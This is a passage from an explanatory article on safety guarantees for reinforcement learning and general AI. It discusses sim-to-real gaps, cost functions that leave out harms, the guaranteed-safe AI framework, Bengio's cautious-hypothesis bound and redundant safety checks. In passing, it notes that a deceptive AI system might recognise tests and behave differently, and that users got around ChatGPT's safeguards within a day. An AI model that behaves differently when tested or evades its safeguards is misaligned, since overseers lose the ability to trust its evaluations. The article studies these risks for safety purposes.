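A simulator that differs from reality causes the same problem from the start. SBSRL can begin with a simulator's predictions, but Vignola and colleagues then require B to cover the difference between the simulator and the real system. Tokmak and colleagues trained policies in six simulated environments, then altered the environments to imitate such differences, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing. Their algorithm corrected the policies without a safety violation. SafeOpt often crashed the lander when its assumed norm was too small,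 and mostly explored little or stopped early when the norm was large. The new algorithm also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials, all safe. These tests began with policies that were still safe after the change, which a designer cannot assume.

### Harm that the cost function leaves out

Suppose the delivery robot's cost function counts only falls. The robot finds a third route that returns 11 per trip and never causes a fall, but passes through a hospital ward and wakes the patients. It takes this route every time. Its uncertainty set contains the true environment and its bound on falls is correct, but neither protects the patients. More data would not help, because a robot that knew every transition probability would make the same choice.

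For even a slight gain in return, an agent that maximises return will accept any amount of harm that its reward function doesn't penalise. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that complex tasks in open-ended settings are difficult to specify without a substantial gap between what the designer wrote and what the designer meant.

Designers can look for this gap by having people examine what the system does and try to make it misbehave. Such tests find examples of harm but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

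One remedy is to use several cost functions and require the policy to stay within the limit for each. If one of them counts disturbed patients, the robot rejects the ward route and loses up to 5 per trip compared with the long route. These cost functions act like an uncertainty set for the designer's intentions, and they fail in the same way if none of them includes the harm. Handing control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations doesn't require a complete list of harms, but the mentor has to recognise or avoid the harm.

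### Guarantees for general AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending quantitative guarantees to AI systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence. What they call a "guaranteed safe" system has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification under the world model. In a robust constrained MDP, the uncertainty set, the cost limit and the safety proof play these roles.

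They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, because it assumes that test conditions resemble those of use. A deceptive system might recognise the test and behave differently, and powerful AI is likely to create situations that no test included. They cite bridges as a historical comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

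They also suggest that a million safe miles would show that a vehicle's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is too optimistic, because a vehicle with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles.

Redundant safety checks can support stronger claims if their failures are independent. If two such checks each fail at most once in 1,000 cases, both fail together at most once in a million. A possible example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an ensemble of different models that detects malicious inputs. The shared trunk in Singh's study shows how independence can fail. If a common fault disables both checks once in 10,000 cases, the combined failure rate is at least 100 times the one-in-a-million bound.

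The family includes a proposal by Yoshua Bengio to bound the probability of harm by the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible. A system would consider many hypotheses about the world, update their probabilities as data arrive, and block an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts too much harm. The argument for such a bound is short:

1. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the average of 1 divided by its probability does not increase as data arrive.
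2. An extension of Markov's inequality to sequences then shows that the true hypothesis has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its initial probability.
3. A system that keeps every hypothesis above this threshold therefore keeps the true one throughout, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
4. The highest risk among the hypotheses it keeps is then at least as high as the true risk.

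If the delivery robot uses this bound, it starts with a 90% probability that p is 0.01 and a 10% probability that p is 0.2, and with δ = 5% it keeps any hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.5%. After 15 short trips without a fall, it drops p = 0.2 and lowers its bound to 0.01. If p is 0.2, only 3.5% of robots complete 15 trips without a fall. But if p is 0.04, which is not one of the robot's hypotheses, 54% do, and they end up with a bound that is a quarter of the true value.

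A practical system would need a list of hypotheses broad enough to include the truth, or something close to it, and a way to find the most cautious plausible one. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, which for a general AI system may include how people, companies and other AI systems respond to it. They suggest overestimating uncertain effects if feasible. As with the robot's uncertainty set, overestimating too much can rule out every useful action.

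The tests by Singh and by Berger and colleagues show that a learned world model can understate its own errors even in small simulated or recorded robot tasks. If a verifier used that stated uncertainty, its proof could be valid for the model but fail to hold in the actual environment. Relying on the proof would therefore require separate evidence that the model is accurate wherever the system might act.

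A similar objection applies to specifications, because words such as "harm" and "cause" have no agreed formal definition that covers every case. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that theoretical definitions exist and that designers can define harm for a particular setting. A chemical plant could have explicit limits on pressure and emissions. For broader uses, they suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them, possibly learned from data. They add that society should ideally decide which risks are acceptable.
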